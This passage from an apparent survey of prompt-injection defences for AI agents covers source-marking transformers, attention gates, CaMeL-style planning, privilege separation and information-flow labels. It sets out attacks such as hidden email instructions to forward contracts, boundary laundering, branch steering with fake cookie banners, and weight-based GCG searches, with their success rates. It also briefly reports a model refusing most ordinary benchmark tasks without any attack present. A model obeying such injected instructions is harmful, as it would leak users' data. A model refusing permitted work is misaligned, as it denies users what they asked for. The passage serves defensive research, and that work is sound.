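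Kariyappa and Suh trained each of three models separately with delimiters, Wu's source vectors and AIR. For each design, they used either supervised training on correct responses (as in StruQ) or training on preferred and rejected responses (as in SecAlign). Fixed attacks succeeded at most 1% of the time in every combination, so comparing the designs required a stronger attack. They used GCG, which uses gradients to improve the attack text step by step.

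| Model | Training | GCG steps | Delimiters | Source vectors at input | AIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | Supervised | 50 | 38.0% | 48.1% | 4.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Preference | 200 | 29.1% | 46.6% | 5.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Supervised | 50 | 88.0% | 36.6% | 22.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Preference | 200 | 32.0% | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Supervised | 50 | 77.0% | 19.9% | 11.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Preference | 200 | 13.0% | 4.0% | 2.8% |

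AIR had the lowest attack success rate in every row, by a factor of 1.4 to 9. Quality fell only slightly, by at most about 4% on a comparison of open-ended answers. Because the models in each row had the same training, these results are good evidence that the position of the mark matters. They are weaker evidence about the rates themselves, because GCG improves with more steps, and 50 or 200 is a short run.

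Penman (2026), in *Semantic Overlays*, goes further and computes a different correction for each token. A small network at the input of every layer except the first reads the vector h of each marked token and changes it by the rule

h ← h + W_out (SiLU(W_g n(h)) ⊙ W_in n(h))

Here n(h) is h rescaled to a standard size, the three W's are learned matrices, SiLU is a smooth function and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. AIR adds the same vector to every untrusted token in a layer, while this correction also depends on the token's current vector. The original model, Qwen3.5 9B, stays frozen, and the small networks have 49 million parameters in total.

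Penman also trained plain per-layer vectors like AIR's on the same data, and they did nearly as well. Both designs scored above 98% on SEP. On TensorTrust, a collection of attacks that people wrote for an online game, attacks succeeded 35.3% of the time with no defence, 13.1% with the vectors and 6.4% with the overlay. Most of the benefit evidently comes from marking the right tokens in every layer.

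Freezing the model also preserved its usefulness. With the overlay, the model answered 93.1% of SEP questions placed in the instruction, compared with 92.5% without it. When Penman instead fine-tuned the weights on the same data, the share fell to between 64% and 80%. The model also copied 500 marked passages without a character error, so marking text can make the model less likely to follow instructions in it without making the text unreadable.

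The attack results are less reassuring. The overlay lowered the success rate of AgentDojo's fixed attacks from 12.8% to zero, but when an attacking model rewrote the injections in another benchmark, 10.8% succeeded, compared with 97% against the unprotected model. The GCG attack, which had access to the model's weights, succeeded on 72% of 50 test items. Training the overlay further on such attacks reduced this to 14%.

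### Labels that limit attention

All the designs so far give the model extra information and leave training to decide what to do with it. The Provenance-Aware Transformer, which Zhang and colleagues at Texas A&M University described in September 2026, also restricts how much the model can look at untrusted text. Its labels, called rings, run from 0 for the system prompt through 1 for the model's own output and 2 for the user and other permitted text to 3 for untrusted text. The first change resembles Wu's:

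x_i = E[t_i] + α S[r_i]

The learned number α can grow during training to keep the label from being drowned out by the token's embedding. The second change is to the attention score between tokens i and j:

a_ij = (q_i · k_j) / √d + B[r_i, r_j]

The vectors q_i and k_j are learned transformations of the two tokens' vectors, and B is a table of 16 numbers that every layer shares. At the start of training, the entries in B for the assistant's or the user's tokens attending to ring 3 are large negative numbers, and the other entries are zero.

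A simple case shows what such a number does. Suppose the model has 50 trusted tokens and 950 untrusted ones to attend to, all with equal scores. It converts scores to shares by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total, so the untrusted text gets 95% of the attention. A bias of −5 multiplies the weight of each untrusted token by e⁻⁵, or about 0.0067, and the untrusted share becomes

(950 × 0.0067) / (50 + 950 × 0.0067) ≈ 0.11

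The email's share of the attention falls to 11%, but the attacker can regain some of it. Making the email ten times longer raises the share to 56% if the scores stay equal. Words that match the attention query can also get higher scores, which offset the bias. A bias of −10 would leave the original email less than 0.1% of the attention. Zhang and colleagues don't publish the values they used.

They trained four models, the largest with eight billion parameters, in two stages. The first stage used 105,000 ordinary examples to adapt the models to the labels. The second used 60,200 examples, 40% of which contained an injection. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same models without the new components. The table shows attack success rates for Llama 3 8B.

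| Test | No defence | Fine-tuning only | Full design | Full design, bias switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEP | 32.5% | 0.8% | 0.7% | 72.0% |
| Classification tasks (from the Data Sentinel work) | 24.1% | 8.6% | 0% | 89.7% |
| Maths tutoring | 17.2% | 0.3% | 0% | 67.6% |
| GCG | 50.7% | 3.2% | 1.4% | Not tested |
| NeuralExec | 48.4% | 19.7% | 1.6% | Not tested |

Fine-tuning alone produced much of the improvement on fixed attacks, while the new components helped most against unfamiliar attacks. On a separate set of classification tasks, attacks on Mistral 7B succeeded 17.8% of the time after fine-tuning alone and 0.03% of the time with the full design.

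GCG and NeuralExec are the adaptive tests. Both attacks had access to the model's weights and ran for 2,000 steps, far longer than Kariyappa and Suh's attacks. But each searched for a single text that would work across many inputs, which is harder than tailoring the text to one user's task. These tests therefore probably understate what an attacker with the weights could do.

The last column shows how much the defence depends on the bias. With the bias switched off, attack success rates across the four models ranged from 8% to 98%, and Llama was more vulnerable than it had been with no defence. This is probably because the bias hid the injections during training, so training did little to make the rest of the network resist them. Skipping the first stage of training left attack success almost unchanged but made the answers much worse. A judge model chose them over the original model's answers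 at most 29% of the time, compared with 43% to 61% for the full design.

### Labels that already locate the attack

The training data has a serious problem because its labels mark exactly which words the model should disregard. To build each example with an injection, Zhang and colleagues took a document in ring 2, inserted an attack and labelled only the attack as ring 3, leaving the rest of the document with its permitted label. The SEP test set comes from the same process, so it has the same problem.

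An email program can't supply such labels, because it can detect that a message came from a stranger but not which sentence in it is an attack. If it could identify that sentence, it could delete it, and a new kind of transformer would be unnecessary.

Zhang and colleagues suggest a more practical policy of putting all outside text in ring 3. The user's assistant would then struggle to read the email it has to summarise. They acknowledge in their discussion of limitations that the design suppresses legitimate text in ring 3 "just as unconditionally" as an injection. None of their utility results measures this loss, because the judge compared answers to ordinary user requests, not to questions about a document in ring 3.

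They don't report how they labelled the other fixed test sets. In a further jailbreak test, they put the jailbreak text in ring 3 and the legitimate task in other rings, and none of the jailbreaks succeeded. A model with almost no access to the jailbreak text would give the same result. The experiments show that a strong bias can hide text once something else has identified it, but they don't provide a prevention rate for an assistant that has to read the whole message.

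### A separate gate for each attention head

Shilov and colleagues avoid this problem by treating everything a tool returns as untrusted. Their design relies on each transformer layer having many attention heads, which compute attention separately and specialise in different jobs. A head that detects instructions can exclude the email while another head still processes it.

For each head, the design learns a number g for every pair of source labels, such as trusted text attending to untrusted text. It adds a term to the attention score:

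a_ij = (q_i · k_j) / √d + log σ(g[r_i, r_j])

The function σ turns g into a gate between 0 and 1, and adding the gate's logarithm to the score multiplies the token's attention weight by the gate. In the example with 50 trusted and 950 untrusted tokens, a gate of 0.1 for the untrusted text and 1 for the trusted text would lower the untrusted share from 95% to 66% in that head. Training adjusts only the gates, which means 46,080 numbers for Llama 3.3 70B, compared with 349 million for SecAlign.

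The strongest test without access to the weights used RL-Hammer, which trains an attacking model by reinforcement learning. Against GPT-OSS-20B, the best attacker succeeded 97% of the time with no defence, 85% with SecAlign and 10% with the gates. Against Llama 3.3 70B, the rates were 99%, 82% and 1%. An attacker trained on GPT-5.6 Luna, a much newer commercial model, succeeded against it 36% of the time. The gates therefore made a small open model harder to attack than Luna, at least in this test.

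Oddly, the attacker that reached 10% had trained on the SecAlign version. The one trained directly against the gates reached only 3%, probably because it succeeded too rarely in training to learn much. A better training scheme for the attacker could well raise these numbers.

An attacker with the weights did much better. Shilov and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol improve an existing attack over 50 rounds to beat the gates on GPT-OSS-20B. The improved attack succeeded in half of the selected AgentDojo cases after about 6 × 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations per case, compared with 2.2 × 10¹⁶ for the undefended model. On another benchmark, InjecAgent, the gates increased the computation required by a factor of 3.2 to 3.6. These increases are useful, but they won't stop an attacker with enough computing power.

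The gates did little harm on ordinary tests. GPT-OSS-20B scored 67.2% on the exam with worked examples, close to its original 68.3%. On AgentDojo, Llama 3.3 70B solved slightly more tasks than before, and the success rate of fixed attacks fell from 23.1% to 0.9%. But on AgentDyn, the share of tasks it solved without attacks fell from 33.7% to 18.3%. One possible reason is that a strict separation would also suppress the helpful third-party instructions in that benchmark. This may not be the whole explanation, because SecAlign also trains models to ignore outside instructions, and it raised the share to 41.7%.

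Shilov and colleagues also found that most heads had learned to attend less to untrusted text, but a minority had learned to attend to it more. GPT-OSS-20B originally warned the user about 11.0% of injected emails. It warned about 28.2% with only the minority's gates switched on, and 3.1% with all the gates on. The complete defence therefore makes the assistant ignore injected instructions, but also makes it less likely to tell the user about them. They also report that suppressing untrusted text equally in all heads is not an adequate substitute for separate gates, which counts against a single shared table like the one in the Provenance-Aware Transformer.

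### Blocking the text completely

A hard mask sets the bias to minus infinity, which in the example cuts the untrusted share of attention to exactly 0%, whatever the email's length or content. The mask also has to block indirect routes. For example, if the user's later tokens can attend to the email, they can pass its content to the assistant, which is why Zhang and colleagues put a negative bias on both routes. Once every route is blocked, the email's wording can't affect the answer, but the assistant also can't summarise the email.

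Separate encoders would fall between the two extremes. One network would read the email and pass its output to the main model through a restricted connection. The protection depends on how much that connection can carry. If it can carry only one of four categories, such as invoice, invitation, complaint or other, an attacker can at worst cause the wrong category to be chosen. A connection that carries thousands of numbers for every word can convey a full summary of the email, but it can also convey the attacker's instruction.

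Networks with separate encoders exist for other purposes, such as a 2024 design, mentioned by Wu and colleagues, in which a small encoder reads long inputs in chunks for a larger model. But nobody appears to have published injection tests of a language model with separate encoders. Pant and colleagues' inseparability theorem does not cover hard masks or separate encoders. That is a reason to try them, but not evidence that they would make a useful assistant. In June 2026 Hashemi Natanzi and Tang still listed attention based on provenance as a direction for research, and warned that source labels could prove "merely decorative".

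The results so far suggest that blocking injections conflicts with reading untrusted text, though less sharply than the hard mask would suggest. Penman's model could quote marked text perfectly and still ignored nearly all fixed injections. But attackers who had the model weights succeeded in at least half of cases against the gates and the original overlay, the two designs that had to read whole untrusted passages. The Provenance-Aware Transformer's 1% to 2% rates come from a design that suppresses the text. The models and attacks differ too much for an exact comparison, but evaluators should use the same labelled documents to test how well a defence resists injections and how well it reads.

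### Long tasks and stronger attackers

The designs that limit attention treat the model's own output as trusted. If the email assistant copies an instruction from a stranger's message into its notes, the notes carry the model's label at the next step, and the gates no longer suppress the instruction. The programming language of Garby and colleagues avoids this by passing the "untrusted" label to anything computed from untrusted text. None of these transformers does this. A developer could label all output as untrusted once the assistant has opened an email, but then the gates would also suppress the assistant's own reasoning.

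Nobody has measured how often this happens. Wu, Zverev, Kariyappa and their colleagues mostly tested single exchanges. Shilov and colleagues tested agents that make several tool calls, but the adaptive attacks they report don't cover tasks in which an agent works for hours and builds up notes.

The models in these experiments are also far behind the frontier models of late 2026. The largest is Llama 3.3 70B, and most of the others have fewer than 15 billion parameters. Every team also added its marks to a model that had already been pretrained without them. Zhang and colleagues point out that a developer could include source labels from the start of pretraining, which might help the model learn their meaning much better. That would require an enormous amount of labelled text, and ordinary web pages don't come with labels that separate instructions from data.

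Some newer models would also need a different mechanism, because gates and biases act on the attention score between two tokens. Layers with linear attention, which takes less compute, don't calculate that score. Qwen3.5 9B uses standard attention in only one layer out of four. AIR and Penman's overlays can work in such a model because they change the tokens' vectors rather than the attention scores.

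Stronger attacks already exist. *May I have your Attention?* (2025) describes one that uses the model's weights to find text that draws attention towards the injected instruction, and it defeated defences based on fine-tuning. This attack would be a natural test of the Provenance-Aware Transformer, whose protection depends on keeping attention away from injected instructions. Kurakin and colleagues built a swarm of attacking agents that doesn't need the weights. Transformers with source labels have not yet been tested against this swarm or in a large public contest.

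## Systems that plan before they read untrusted text

In nearly every design so far, the model that reads the stranger's email also chooses the assistant's tool calls, and the defence tries to keep the email from affecting that choice. A system can instead give the two jobs to separate models. If the model that chooses the tool calls never receives the email, nothing in the email can change its decision, even if that model would obey any instruction it read. Sending more emails doesn't help the attacker. But the assistant has to decide what to do before it knows what the email contains.

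### Two models and a controller

Willison (2023) proposed the basic design in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. A privileged model receives the user's requests and can call tools. A quarantined model reads untrusted content but has no tools, and the rest of the system treats it as if an attacker controlled it. Ordinary software, called the controller, passes messages between the two models. It stores untrusted text under a variable name and gives the privileged model only the name.

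Suppose the user asks for a summary of the latest email. The privileged model issues a command to fetch the message, and the controller stores the message as VAR1. When the privileged model issues a command to summarize VAR1, the controller inserts the message into a prompt for the quarantined model and stores the output as VAR2. The privileged model then issues a command to display VAR2. If the message contains an instruction to forward the contracts, then of the two models, only the quarantined one receives it, and that model can't search files or send mail.

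Willison allowed the quarantined model's answer to go back to the privileged model only when the task is to sort a message into one of a few fixed categories. The controller can check that the answer is exactly one of those categories before passing it on.

An attacker can still control the summary. It might contain false information or persuade the user to paste encoded private data into a website. It might include an image whose web address contains private text, so that displaying the summary sends the text to the attacker. Willison therefore wanted to restrict links and images to approved addresses. Users can also defeat the design by pasting a stranger's text into their own request, which the privileged model trusts. Willison called the solution "pretty bad" because it makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single feature that leaks raw text to the privileged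 model would undo the protection.

### CaMeL

The 2025 Google DeepMind paper *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al.) describes another weakness. Suppose the user asks the email assistant to send a supplier the document requested in the supplier's last message. The reply address and the document's name are both in that message, so the quarantined model has to extract them. An injection can make it return the attacker's address and the name of the contracts file. The privileged model then follows its original plan, sending the document named in one variable to the address in the other.

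Their system, CaMeL, keeps the two models and adds checks on the values that pass between them. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it works. The privileged model first turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python. For the supplier's document, the program might look like this:

```
mail = get_last_email(sender="supplier")
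address = quarantined_llm("Find the reply address", mail)
name = quarantined_llm("Which document do they want?", mail)
document = find_file(name)
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=document)
```

The privileged model writes all five lines before anything opens the message. A special interpreter then runs them in order, calling the quarantined model for the second and third. The program can also require the answer to be in a certain format, such as an email address.

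The interpreter attaches tags, called capabilities, to every value to record where it came from and who may read it. Because the program computed the address from the supplier's message, the address also carries the message's tag. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a security policy. The policy might always allow reading mail, but allow sending it only to a trusted recipient who has permission to read the attachment. Here the recipient's address came from an email, so unless it is on a list the user trusts, the interpreter stops and asks the user to approve it. It would do the same for an honest supplier with a new address, because the policy depends on the source of the address and not on whether the email looks suspicious.

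The original attack, on a request to summarise the morning's mail, fails earlier. The program for that request reads the messages, has the quarantined model summarise them and displays the result. It has no code that searches files or sends anything, so the stranger's instruction can't cause either action.

The split can also improve privacy. Extracting an address is easier than writing a program, so the quarantined model could be small enough to run on the user's own machine. The company that provides the privileged model would then never see the user's mail.

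### What the guarantee covers

The main guarantee is control-flow integrity, which Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) define in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* Let u be the user's request plus other trusted information, such as the descriptions of the tools, and let P(u) be the program that the privileged model writes from it. In symbols, their definition requires that for any untrusted content x,

calls(u, x) ∈ paths(P(u))

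The left side is the sequence of tool calls that the system makes, and the right side is the set of sequences that the program permits. Untrusted content can affect which permitted sequence occurs and what values it uses, but it can't add a sequence to the set. If the program sends the user's calendar in reply to meeting requests and archives all other messages, the sender can choose between those outcomes. Control-flow integrity is therefore much weaker than noninterference.

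CaMeL's policies add protection for the values, but somebody has to write the policies correctly. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that prompt injection is "not fully solved", because users have to specify and maintain policies and may tire of approving requests. Willison considers CaMeL the first credible defence that doesn't just add more AI, but he is nervous about any system that needs users to think about security policies.

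The guarantee also assumes that the user's request contains no pasted attacks, that every tool call goes through the interpreter, and that the tool descriptions are trustworthy, because the privileged model reads them before it plans. *SPA* (2026) describes ACE, a design that relaxes the last assumption. Its planner works with abstract tools, which it derives from the user's request before it sees the name or description of any installed tool.

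The interpreter's tags must also capture every way untrusted content can affect a value. Peters-Gill and colleagues report that Garby and colleagues found cases that CaMeL's tags miss. Suppose a program sets a reply to "yes" and changes it to "no" if an email mentions a deadline. If the email doesn't mention one, the program skips the change, and the reply can keep its trusted tag even though the email determined it. Garby and colleagues also found that CaMeL can leak information by retrying failed programs, because whether a policy blocks a program may depend on private data.

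No one has proved the complete CaMeL system secure. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* describes CaMeL's security as "argued by design rather than proved", and gives machine-checked proofs about small formal models of the same idea. In these formal models, the quarantined language model reads the user's private notes as well as the attacker's message. Without tags, that language model can copy the notes into an answer that the plan then sends to the attacker. Tags combined with a ban on sending private values stop this leak, but they also block the reply the user wanted.

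Even with tags, a program can leak private data through its choice of branch. One of the models sends the attacker a 1 or a 0 depending on the quarantined model's answer. Both numbers are public constants, so both pass the policy check, but an injection can make the choice depend on the private notes. The attacker learns one bit, and could presumably learn more by triggering the task again. CaMeL has a strict mode meant to close this leak by tagging values with the conditions that led to them, but these proofs don't cover that mode. Information can also leak through refusals if the attacker can see what the system refused to send.

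### The cost of planning in advance

Debenedetti and colleagues wrote that CaMeL "effectively solves" AgentDojo. Peters-Gill and colleagues later tested CaMeL without any security policies on MultiAgentDojo, a version of AgentDojo that divides the tools among several agents. They ran 949 attack cases on each of five models, with a separate CaMeL program for each agent. The average attack success rate fell from 12.9% to 0.2%. For GPT-4.1 it fell from 36.1% to 0.5%, and for Gemini 2.5 Pro from 24.6% to 0.4%. The benchmark's fixed attacks never succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, so these results provide little evidence of how much CaMeL protects the newest models. CaMeL's design is a stronger reason to trust it than these test results.

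CaMeL reduced the share of tasks completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points on 112 professional tasks from AssetOpsBench, a benchmark about industrial equipment. The loss was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Utility also fell on MultiAgentDojo, although Fable's results there are hard to interpret because it refused 52 of the 97 user tasks even with no attack present.

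Most of the failures came from committing to a program before seeing any data. Sometimes a tool's result showed that the task needed another step, which an ordinary agent would have taken. In other cases, an agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for similar ones, and the program continued anyway. Writing the program also requires knowing the format of each tool's output in advance, so developers must add it to the tool's description. This is a small, one-time job.

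Stronger models lose less performance by planning first because their plans cover more of what could happen. But some requests can't be planned in advance. If the user tells the email assistant to do whatever the supplier's message asks, the necessary tool calls depend on untrusted text that the planner never reads.

### Designs for narrower jobs

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable safety guarantees as long as both the agents and their defences rely on current language models. They recommend building agents for limited jobs, so that untrusted content can't trigger any action with harmful consequences. They describe six designs and apply them to ten examples that range from customer service to software engineering.

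| Design | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Little through tool results, because none return to the model |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes a list of tool calls before reading anything untrusted | Change the content of a planned call, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns a simple answer | Get the attacker's own document wrongly classified |
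| Dual LLM | The privileged model handles untrusted values only by name | Corrupt the values behind the names |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program, as in CaMeL | Corrupt data that passes through the program |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Influence the database query made from the prompt |

The last design defends against direct injection. If a customer tells a car dealer's chatbot to offer a large discount, the system turns the request into a database search and deletes the customer's words before the chatbot replies.

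Map-reduce would suit a user who wants all of this month's invoices sent to an accountant. A separate model reads each file and outputs only whether it is an invoice. A malicious file can be misclassified as an invoice, but the attacker could have achieved the same by planting a fake invoice. The malicious file can't cause the assistant to send any other file.

### Returning only numbers and fixed choices

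Jacob and colleagues extend this idea to tasks in which the next step depends on what the quarantined model reads. Their method, type-directed privilege separation, lets that model return whole numbers, decimals, true-or-false values and choices from a list the developer wrote in advance. It may also return short lists of these. The privileged model can use the answers to change its plan, but it never receives free text from an outsider.

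Answers limited to a score or a fixed set of choices are safer because they can carry very little information. A score from 0 to 10 has 11 possible values, so it can carry at most about 3.5 bits. A sentence of 100 characters, drawn from 26 letters and a space, can carry about 475 bits, which is more than enough for an instruction and an address. A fixed set of choices is safer than a score because the developer has checked every possible answer.

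The limits on size matter because a long enough integer can encode any text, for example with two digits per letter. Jacob and colleagues limit the length of lists to prevent this kind of encoding, but they argue that an integer can't represent an instruction. A privileged model might well not decode and obey such a number, but developers can rule out the possibility by giving every number a range.

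Jacob and colleagues first published the method in September 2025, and a later version of the paper reports tests on three agents. In the shopping agent, the quarantined model scores each product review from 0 to 10 for relevance and for how strongly it supports the product. The privileged model receives only the median scores and the number of reviews, so one hostile review among many honest ones can hardly affect the decision. The calendar agent, which arranges meetings by email, receives the other person's suggested times as choices from a fixed list of slots.

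The third agent fixes software bugs. The quarantined model reads the bug report and returns the type of bug, the numbers of the files involved and the relevant lines. A planner uses these to write three repair plans. A judge model that has read the report then returns only the number of the best plan, so an attacker who controls the judge can only choose among three plans the attacker didn't write.

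| Agent | Model | Tasks solved, undefended | Tasks solved, defended | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | GPT-4o | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Calendar | GPT-4o | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | GPT-5.2 | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The shopping and calendar agents lost no utility, because nearly everything they need from outsiders fits in a few numbers or times. The bug-fixing agent could no longer solve about a third of the tasks it had solved before, because the explanation in a bug report is often essential to the repair. Jacob and colleagues needed considerable testing to find a good set of fields for that agent. Running at least two agents also requires more computation.

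Each test used a single fixed attack, but the security argument doesn't depend on how the attack is worded. The argument doesn't cover false information, so an attacker can still make the quarantined model give a bad product a high score or point the repair agent to the wrong file.

### Untrusted text that comes back as trusted

A system can keep untrusted text away from a planner and later pass it to that planner. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with three agents, each protected by CaMeL. The user asks an orchestrator, an agent that delegates work to others, to send Julie a Slack message summarising the job applicants. A second agent fetches the applicants' records from a database in which an attacker has hidden an instruction. The orchestrator's program then has a quarantined model summarise the records.

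Up to this point, both programs run as planned. The orchestrator then writes the summary into its request to the agent that sends messages. That agent treats the request as coming from its user, so its privileged model reads the attacker's instruction and writes a program that also emails the data to an outside address. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. It caused every successful attack on CaMeL in their benchmark.

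The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, separates a request to another agent into an instruction and a set of values that the receiving planner can't read. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. No attack succeeded in the 949 cases on any of the five models. On AssetOpsBench, multi-CaMeL reduced utility by a further 3.2 percentage points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models.

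Jacob and colleagues' calendar agent may have a similar weakness over time. When it books a meeting, it adds a free-text description from the other person's emails, which its privileged model can't read at that point. But that model can read the calendar when it arranges the next meeting, and the calendar may now contain an attacker's text. Their tests arranged only one meeting at a time, so they would not have caught this. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* makes the general point that a calendar is not a trusted source if outsiders can write to it.

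### Agents that use a screen

Agents that control a computer through screenshots and clicks normally look at the screen before each action, so they seem poorly suited to planning in advance. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write a program with branches for many possible screens. At each step, a quarantined vision model describes the screen, a second check compares the description with what the planner expected, and the program takes the matching branch. Programs written with this method, called CaMeL-NOVA, averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five tool calls and four branches for CaMeL's programs in AgentDojo. Roughly half of the steps in the CaMeL-NOVA programs were fallbacks that never ran.

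On OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, CaMeL-NOVA reportedly retains up to 57% of a frontier model's performance. That figure allows five attempts per task and assumes someone can pick out the successful one. Of the 109 automatically graded tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could solve without the defence, CaMeL-NOVA solved 62 within five attempts but only 31 on the first. A small model, UI-TARS, scored 24.4% without the defence and 29.0% with it, but the higher figure allows three attempts. Its first attempts alone, counted the same way, come to about 22%.

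CaMeL-NOVA used 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended agent. The researchers' adaptation of FIDES, which calls its planner again at every step, used 29.6 times as many.

An attacker who can't add steps to the program can still try to make it take the wrong branch, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. Most plans for web tasks include a step that finds and closes a cookie notice, so the researchers put a fake notice inside an advertisement. The agent clicked it and went to the attacker's website. Policies based on the tool being called don't help much, because a click, unlike a call to send an email, has no fixed meaning. Checking the page's code stopped the simplest version of the attack but not a more elaborate banner, and small changes to an image's pixels could fool a second vision model as well.

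Foerster and colleagues reply that the attacker can still use only actions already in the plan, and that steering a specific plan, such as a bank transfer, would require fooling the vision model several times. This restricts the attacker but leaves many harmful outcomes possible. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of such attacks. Across 74 set-ups, the attacks succeeded 90.5% of the time against an ordinary agent and 87.8% against CaMeL-NOVA without security policies.

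The comparison doesn't show that planning in advance is useless, because most of these attacks exploit what control-flow integrity doesn't prevent. CaMeL-NOVA blocked all 51 attacks from another benchmark, OS-Harm. But in a small group of attacks meant to test for actions outside the plan, 89% succeeded against it, presumably because planned clicks could produce the same harmful result.

### Policies written by a model

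Zingrillo and colleagues propose a defence called COBRA. Before the agent starts, a trusted model limits which websites, operations and values each branch may use. Ordinary software then checks the web requests and tool calls that result from the agent's clicks. None of the 199 attacks in their benchmark succeeded against COBRA, and it blocked a legitimate action in four of 138 runs without attacks.

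COBRA completes fewer tasks than an ordinary agent when the same model serves as both planner and vision model. On 361 computer tasks with up to five attempts each, Claude Sonnet 5 completed 51.0% as an ordinary agent and 38.8% with COBRA. For Kimi K2.5, the share fell from 42.1% to 25.5%. GPT-5 as planner and the small UI-TARS as vision model together completed 36.8%, at about $0.33 per task. UI-TARS alone completed 23.5%, but much of the gain probably came from adding a stronger model.

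The model that writes COBRA's limits can also get them wrong. Zingrillo and colleagues compared the model's limits with their own in 30 cases, and 28 matched. In the other two, the model's limits blocked something the user had authorised in one case and permitted something the user hadn't in the other. An attacker who finds limits that are too permissive doesn't need to defeat the software that enforces them.

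COBRA also has trouble when a task needs a value from a source it doesn't trust. In 11 tasks, the request left out a value such as a delivery address, and COBRA asked the user for it. It completed 10 of these tasks when the simulated user supplied the value. When the user told it to use the address on file, it stopped safely every time without completing the task.

How precisely COBRA can limit an agent's actions depends on whether it has an approved description of the website's operations. With one, it can let the agent comment on a software project but not add an access key. Without one, it can only restrict which sites the agent contacts. In a test on copies of GitLab and Reddit, 14 of 19 attacks succeeded without the descriptions, all of them through the site the user had asked the agent to visit. All 19 failed when the descriptions were provided.

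Some harmful actions never appear in a form that COBRA can check. A shopping site's checkout request may list the items but not the total, so COBRA can't enforce a price limit. An email program may send messages through SMTP, the standard mail protocol, which COBRA doesn't inspect.

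## Data labels, tool permissions and human approval

A planner that never reads the supplier's email can't carry out a request to follow the instructions in it. Several designs therefore let the agent read the email before deciding what to do, then limit its actions. Software outside the model checks each tool call against a set of rules, so an attacker who controls the model still has to find a harmful call that the rules permit.

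### Labels that follow the data

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe FIDES, a Microsoft design that attaches two labels to every piece of data. The integrity label is either "trusted" or "untrusted". The confidentiality label lists the people who may read the data, which for an email could be its sender and recipients. Anything computed from two pieces of data gets a combined label:

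(i₁, R₁) ⊔ (i₂, R₂) = (i, R₁ ∩ R₂)

Here i is untrusted if either i₁ or i₂ is, and only people on both lists of readers may read the result.

The conversation and anything the model writes take on the labels of everything the model has read, as in the programming language of Garby and colleagues. A single untrusted email would therefore make all of the agent's later tool calls untrusted. To avoid this, FIDES checks each field of a tool result before the model receives it. If a field would make a trusted conversation untrusted, FIDES stores it and shows the model only a variable name. For example, the model might receive an email's arrival time, with a variable name in place of its text.

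As in CaMeL, the planner in FIDES can pass these variables to tools or have a quarantined model answer questions about them. But the FIDES planner chooses one step at a time and can request the full hidden text. If it reads that text, the conversation becomes untrusted and the planner loses some permissions for the rest of the task.

### A blocked call and an allowed call

In their AgentDojo experiments, Costa and colleagues let the agent send money, delete mail or share files only if the model chose to do so in a trusted conversation. The agent could also send an email from an untrusted conversation, but only if every recipient was already allowed to read everything in the email and the email contained no untrusted links.

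Suppose the email assistant reads the stranger's message in full and obeys the instruction to forward the contracts:

1. The conversation starts with only the user's request, which FIDES treats as trusted and readable by anyone.
2. The stranger's message is untrusted, and its readers are the user and the stranger. The conversation takes on the same label.
3. The assistant fetches the contracts, which only the user and the user's lawyer may read. The conversation is still untrusted, and its only permitted reader is now the user.
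4. The assistant tries to send the contracts to the outside address. The software blocks the call because the conversation is untrusted and the recipient isn't a permitted reader.

This check doesn't depend on the wording of the stranger's message. Before step 3, the assistant could still have replied to the stranger, because the stranger was allowed to read everything in the conversation up to that point.

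Suppose the user asks the assistant to summarise the morning's messages and send the summary to a manager. The assistant leaves the messages hidden, has the quarantined model write the summary into a variable, and sends that variable to the manager. The software allows the call even though the manager wasn't a recipient of the original messages, because the conversation is still trusted and the decision to send the summary must therefore have come from the user.

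The stranger can still put false statements in the summary. More seriously, the payment rule checks where the decision to pay came from but not where the account number came from, so the assistant could still pay a fake invoice into an attacker's account. Costa and colleagues also describe a stricter rule that requires the payment's arguments, including the account number, to be trusted. That rule would block this payment, but it would also block an honest one if the account number appears only on the invoice.

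FIDES guarantees a property called explicit secrecy, which is weaker than noninterference. Explicit secrecy prevents the agent from copying secret data directly to people who may not read it, but an observer may still learn something about the data from which tools the agent calls. Costa and colleagues consider noninterference too restrictive, because an agent that had read anything secret could hardly call a tool with publicly visible effects.

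### Tasks lost and approvals saved

With GPT-4o and one of AgentDojo's fixed attacks, Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful injections against an undefended agent. With FIDES in place but its policy checks turned off, 21 succeeded, because the planner could read hidden text and then continue with all its permissions. With the checks on, AgentDojo's scoring counted three successes, but the researchers inspected them and rejected all three, which left none. They did not count injections that only changed the wording of an answer, or actions that the policy allowed.

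The next table gives the share of tasks each agent completed with OpenAI's o1 model when there were no attacks. The middle design has labels and policy checks but no hidden variables. The last column is the share of tasks in which the agent has to see a tool's result before choosing its next step.

| Environment | Undefended | Labels and checks only | FIDES | Steps depend on results |
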